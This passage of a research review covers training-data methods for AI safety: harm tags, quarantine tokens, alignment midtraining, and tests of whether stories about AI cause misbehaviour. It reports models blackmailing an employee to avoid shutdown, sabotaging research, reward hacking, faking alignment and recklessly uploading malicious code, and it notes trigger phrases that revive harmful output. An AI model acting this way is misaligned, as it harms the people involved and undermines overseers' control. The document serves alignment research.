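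The last step was to add a harm tag, a special token inserted at random places in harmful documents, amounting to 5% of their length. Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token instead comes before the text it labels, so the model can use it to predict what follows. Because the harm tag can appear anywhere in a harmful document, a model that learns to predict it also learns to estimate whether the current text is harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this estimate to filter several candidate continuations. It discards the half after which the harm tag is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

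All the models went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they almost never complied with harmful requests. The models differed once the team finetuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests after this finetuning. Each row from the third onward adds to the row above it.

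| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harm tag and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removing all text with a score above 0 made the model slightly less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Average scores on nine general benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for the models without the harm tag, but the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7% with the refusal and moral education data.

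These results support keeping harmful subjects in the data, but only the last row tests labels. The refusal dialogues and moral education are new, desirable text, and the dialogues closely resemble post-training data used earlier in training. The final drop also depends on SafeBeam, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off.

### Does the feedback have to come from the start?

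Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should use feedback throughout pretraining. To test this, they took models that had completed 50% or 90% of standard training and used conditional training for the rest. On private data, where a lower score is better, feedback throughout gave 0.0013, feedback for the last 1.66 billion tokens gave 0.0018, and feedback for roughly the last 300 million gave 0.0023. (The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last run, but that is the whole training budget, and its setup description says 300 million.) Late feedback was also less robust to attack. The late-feedback model's score after one round was as bad as the score of the model with feedback throughout after ten.

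The experiment doesn't separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback. The model trained with labels throughout saw twice as many labeled tokens as one late model and about eleven times as many as the other. Adding new control tokens to a half-trained model also caused a temporary drop in performance that lasted about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The team compared PHF only with supervised finetuning. They also tried RL but left it out because its results were not competitive, so the experiment provides little evidence about how PHF compares with well-tuned RL.

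Later work suggests that developers don't need to label all of their pretraining data. Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, and Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the data. However, *Dolma* (2024), which surveys how developers document their training data, concludes that Google gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the method.

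In a better-documented case, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters and put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before some of the text. They labeled most of the clearly toxic samples and most of the clearly harmless ones, about 35% of the data, and left the rest alone. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. But nearly all of this gain appeared only when the researchers also put the non-toxic label before the prompt. The labels did little to change the models' default behavior but made them controllable, so someone who controls the label could also use it to ask for toxic text.

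But labeling a fraction of the data is different from starting late, because the labels can be spread over all of training. Two other experiments test timing more directly. In one, Maini and colleagues introduced the harm tag only in finetuning, after standard pretraining. After the mathematics training, this model answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model trained with the tag from the start. As in the 2023 experiment, the model that had the tag earlier also saw far more tagged text.

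In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced Maini and colleagues' data at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The models saw only safe text until that data was introduced.

The best time to start depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After finetuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best both before and after finetuning, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the harm tag means. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the tags came early. But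 even with SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much harder to break with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an algorithm optimizes to make a model comply.

This is evidence against a general rule that the earliest start is best. It doesn't directly contradict Korbak and colleagues' result, because the late-starting models in the two experiments had seen different amounts of unlabeled harmful text. Korbak and colleagues' models had already spent half or more of their training imitating such text, while Sam and colleagues' had seen almost none. Both results are compatible with the idea that developers can delay the labels as long as they also delay the harmful text. The models that started later also saw less of the special data, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so quantity alone can't explain the pattern.

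### A quarantine token

Post-training data can also contain harmful examples mixed with examples that teach something useful. Inoculation prompting is a way to teach the model only the useful part. During finetuning, developers add an instruction to produce the harmful behavior, and they leave it out when people use the model. They want the model to associate the harmful behavior with the instruction, much as conditional training associates insults with the "bad" token. But because the instruction consists of ordinary words, similar words in a later prompt can bring the behavior back.

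The research group Geodesic tried to solve this with a new token that had no prior meaning (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*). They used the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, about a thousand times more than the 2023 models. In midtraining, the group trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and normally everywhere else, and explained that the mode exists for safety research.

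After some general training on conversations, the team finetuned the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, using an instruction that put the model in quarantine mode. In some versions, the answers were also in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English. The team hoped the model would keep the style but drop the bad advice once the token was removed.

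The special midtraining partly worked. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same finetuning and instructions but no special midtraining. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The styles carried over to some degree. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, led to less dangerous advice, did about as well on the broader tests and preserved the styles better.

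The results with RL were more mixed. When the team rewarded the model only for dangerous advice, midtraining on a mix of three kinds of bad behavior kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better than midtraining. In that setting, the midtrained models' bad behavior became partly tied to the formatting instructions, so it returned when a prompt included similar ones.

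The model also gave dangerous advice more often when the prompt used ordinary words related to the token. Telling it that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. Before the finetuning on dangerous advice, the model gave none in response to these prompts. Developers therefore can't prevent this behavior just by blocking the token, since they can't block every ordinary word with a related meaning.

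More midtraining data did not reliably help either. In a separate series of runs, dangerous advice was least common with 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, at 26%, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough documents, the model may learn the descriptions of bad behavior better than the condition attached to them. The same method was not consistently effective on a model with 30 billion parameters, and on one with 550 billion it reduced broad misalignment but not dangerous advice. Misalignment fell somewhat even when the documents described a quarantine mode that only made the AI talk about baking, so part of the benefit may come from having a separate mode at all.

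The setup was also easier than the problem developers face. The team knew which training stage contained the harmful examples and used the token only there. The styles the team wanted to keep were probably ones the model already knew from pretraining, so the experiment does not show whether a model could learn a new skill from mixed data without adopting the harmful behavior.

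## Do stories and warnings about AI make models misbehave?

Internet text also includes novels about computers that turn on their makers, research papers on how an AI could deceive its developers, and news reports of chatbots behaving badly. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that such text makes models misbehave. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set it out in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), which he published under the name TurnTrout.

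The proposed mechanism is that a base model, which is trained to predict text, learns how different kinds of characters tend to act because this improves its predictions. When a prompt asks it to continue a conversation as an AI assistant, it draws on the text about AIs in its training data. If most stories about an AI facing shutdown end with the AI resisting, then resistance is a likely continuation of a prompt that threatens an AI assistant with shutdown. Researchers use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behavior that a base model predicts for an AI assistant.

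Turner has called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI going wrong, doubts that its own writing does much harm. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that one more story would matter little among the thousands about good and bad AIs and the millions about good and bad people. It adds that if experiments did show a problem, developers could filter their data, which would be more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the risks.

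### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed in what it included about AI. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI, cutting 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

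The test had 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI assistant two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the official specification or make it loyal to the assistant's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team held out the other 1,503, which came from the textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

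| Training data | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They raised the rate by six points on the questions they covered and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The model trained on bad examples scored 51%, so on average it had no preference between behaving well and misbehaving.

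The filtered model is better evidence for the hypothesis, since removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points. But the blocklist also removed text about well-behaved AIs, so the result does not isolate the effect of stories about misbehaving ones.

All four models then went through the same post-training on example conversations and preference data. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples was also better aligned than the unfiltered one, contrary to what a simple version of the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target behavior that appeared often in a model's training data, as in the earlier experiment with 4chan posts.

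The good examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. They also worked when the team added them late. After post-training, a model given them only in the last 1% of base-model training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many, spread over all of training.

These numbers probably overstate how much the good examples would help in practice. The documents show AIs taking the same actions that the matching questions count as aligned. The held-out questions avoid that overlap, but the same model wrote them in the same format, so the trained models may have learned to recognize what an aligned answer looks like. Models of this size could not handle realistic agent tasks, and their post-training included no RL. In a separate experiment, the good examples failed to prevent emergent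 misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow finetuning.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has applied the idea to much more capable models. In 2025, it published tests of whether models acting as agents would cause harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

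Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the misbehavior. Anthropic's alignment training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from other parts of post-training, or alignment training might have left gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without agent tools. They argue that, as a result, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes.

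Their evidence includes a test in which a model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged it much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high with its own name. The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents before finetuning them on general chats. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, which did not target the test scenarios. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

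The improvement also persisted through RL. The team further trained four versions of a smaller model in environments that reward harmless behavior. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned, and alignment improved during RL even in the version without the documents. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty rewards did not cause the blackmail.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a public statement in which Anthropic said it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments support that claim only indirectly, because Anthropic did not train a model without such text. Documents about good behavior could reduce bad behavior whatever its cause. The effect of the name "Claude" might mean only that the model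 had learned to associate the name with its alignment training.

Ordinary chat data also reduced misbehavior. In one experiment, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas cut the average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. This fits the idea that alignment training had gaps, but it is weak evidence about where the model learned to blackmail.

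The experimental models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, so knowledge of it does not explain these results. Anthropic's shorter post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, but these scores are harder to interpret. Models pretrained after mid-2025 may have read about the blackmail scenario, and Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

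In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on open models. They first trained a model on documents explaining the principles it should follow, then finetuned it on simple conversations that follow them. In agent scenarios like the blackmail test, misaligned behavior fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the simple conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. For Qwen3-32B, however, finetuning on enough conversations with written reasoning worked as well without the documents.

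### A negative result at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third trained on neither set. All three then learned to reason from example answers and from RL on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

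The three models ranked as the hypothesis predicts on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller, and they shrank further on the held-out questions. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most of the seven chat tests. The model trained on good examples blackmailed less, but the one trained on bad examples scored better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The three models' averages did not differ significantly in agent tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

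The chat results also count against the claim that bad examples do harm. The model trained on bad examples did at least as well on every chat test as the model with no extra documents, and clearly better on blackmail. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in it behave well or badly. It also warns that the documents may instead help models recognize when they are being tested.

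### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments.

| | Geodesic's 6.9B models | Anthropic's Claude models | OpenAI's o4-mini-like model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs making good or bad choices | Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | AIs making good or bad choices |
| Amount | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
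| Later training | Chats and preference data, some on safety | Chats, then RL for harmlessness | Reasoning examples and RL, no safety training |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Agent scenarios | Two-choice questions, chats, agent tasks |
| Effect of good examples | Large | Large | Small on the questions, little or none elsewhere |

Anthropic and OpenAI used similar amounts of text, so the amount cannot explain the gap between their results. Differences between their tests explain some of it. Both companies found that good examples reduced blackmail, and OpenAI's two-choice results were in the same direction as the original results. They disagree mostly about whether the benefit extends to other agent tasks, which Tice and colleagues did not test.

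Later training probably explains more. Anthropic followed its documents with training that also rewarded good behavior, whereas OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents did little without conversations that put the principles into practice, which OpenAI's setup lacked. Anthropic's documents also described a particular character, Claude, and gave reasons for its behavior, while OpenAI's described many unrelated AIs.

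In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily later training can override what a model learned from documents. They taught models to assign crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fairness rules or for maximum profit. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

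The type of later training mattered too. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised finetuning, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, RL weakened the effect only slightly. OpenAI's model also reasoned, so RL is a less certain explanation for OpenAI's result.

OpenAI may also have added the documents too late. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of an ideal assistant, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Models with 3 billion parameters made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas when the reflections were included throughout pretraining, but not when the same reflections were included only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points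 in a smaller training run to 19 in a larger one. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also added its documents after pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning as a rival source

Misbehavior can also come from RL. Models can learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that standard alignment training then made the models behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved in agent tasks.

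In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with RL on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Only models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague.

They then tried to prevent this with 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws in training environments. The documents changed what the model said about cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after RL, the model was more misaligned than models without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In models without the documents, adding an instruction that permitted cheating during RL did prevent the broader misalignment.

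The two accounts may be connected. Jose and Stastny suggest that cheating leads to wider misbehavior because the model already associates one with the other, and that their documents failed to break this association. The model could have learned it from ordinary text about people, without science fiction. Some evidence also suggests that pretraining affects how far misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on artificial data and found that misalignment from one difficult task spread more widely when pretraining included more misaligned examples.

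AI agents' recent misbehavior in the real world does not look much like science fiction. In 2026, Anthropic analyzed incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and kept insisting that its environment was simulated despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic describes this as recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of the assigned task. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight.

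RL that rewards only success would be expected to make a model determined to finish a task whatever the consequences, but Anthropic did not establish that RL caused this behavior. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which appeared in RL transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment environments to RL reduced the biased reasoning. The company has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior. RL does not always make models worse. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during RL, even without safety training.

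Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has responded to such findings by shifting its focus from full pretraining runs to midtraining and early post-training. It now thinks RL on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. It is training large open models with RL on agent tasks to see whether a better starting point can stop them from learning to misbehave. The evidence so far is mixed. The quarantine midtraining that O'Brien and colleagues tested was only partly effective, though it helped even when its documents described a different kind of misbehavior from the finetuning examples.
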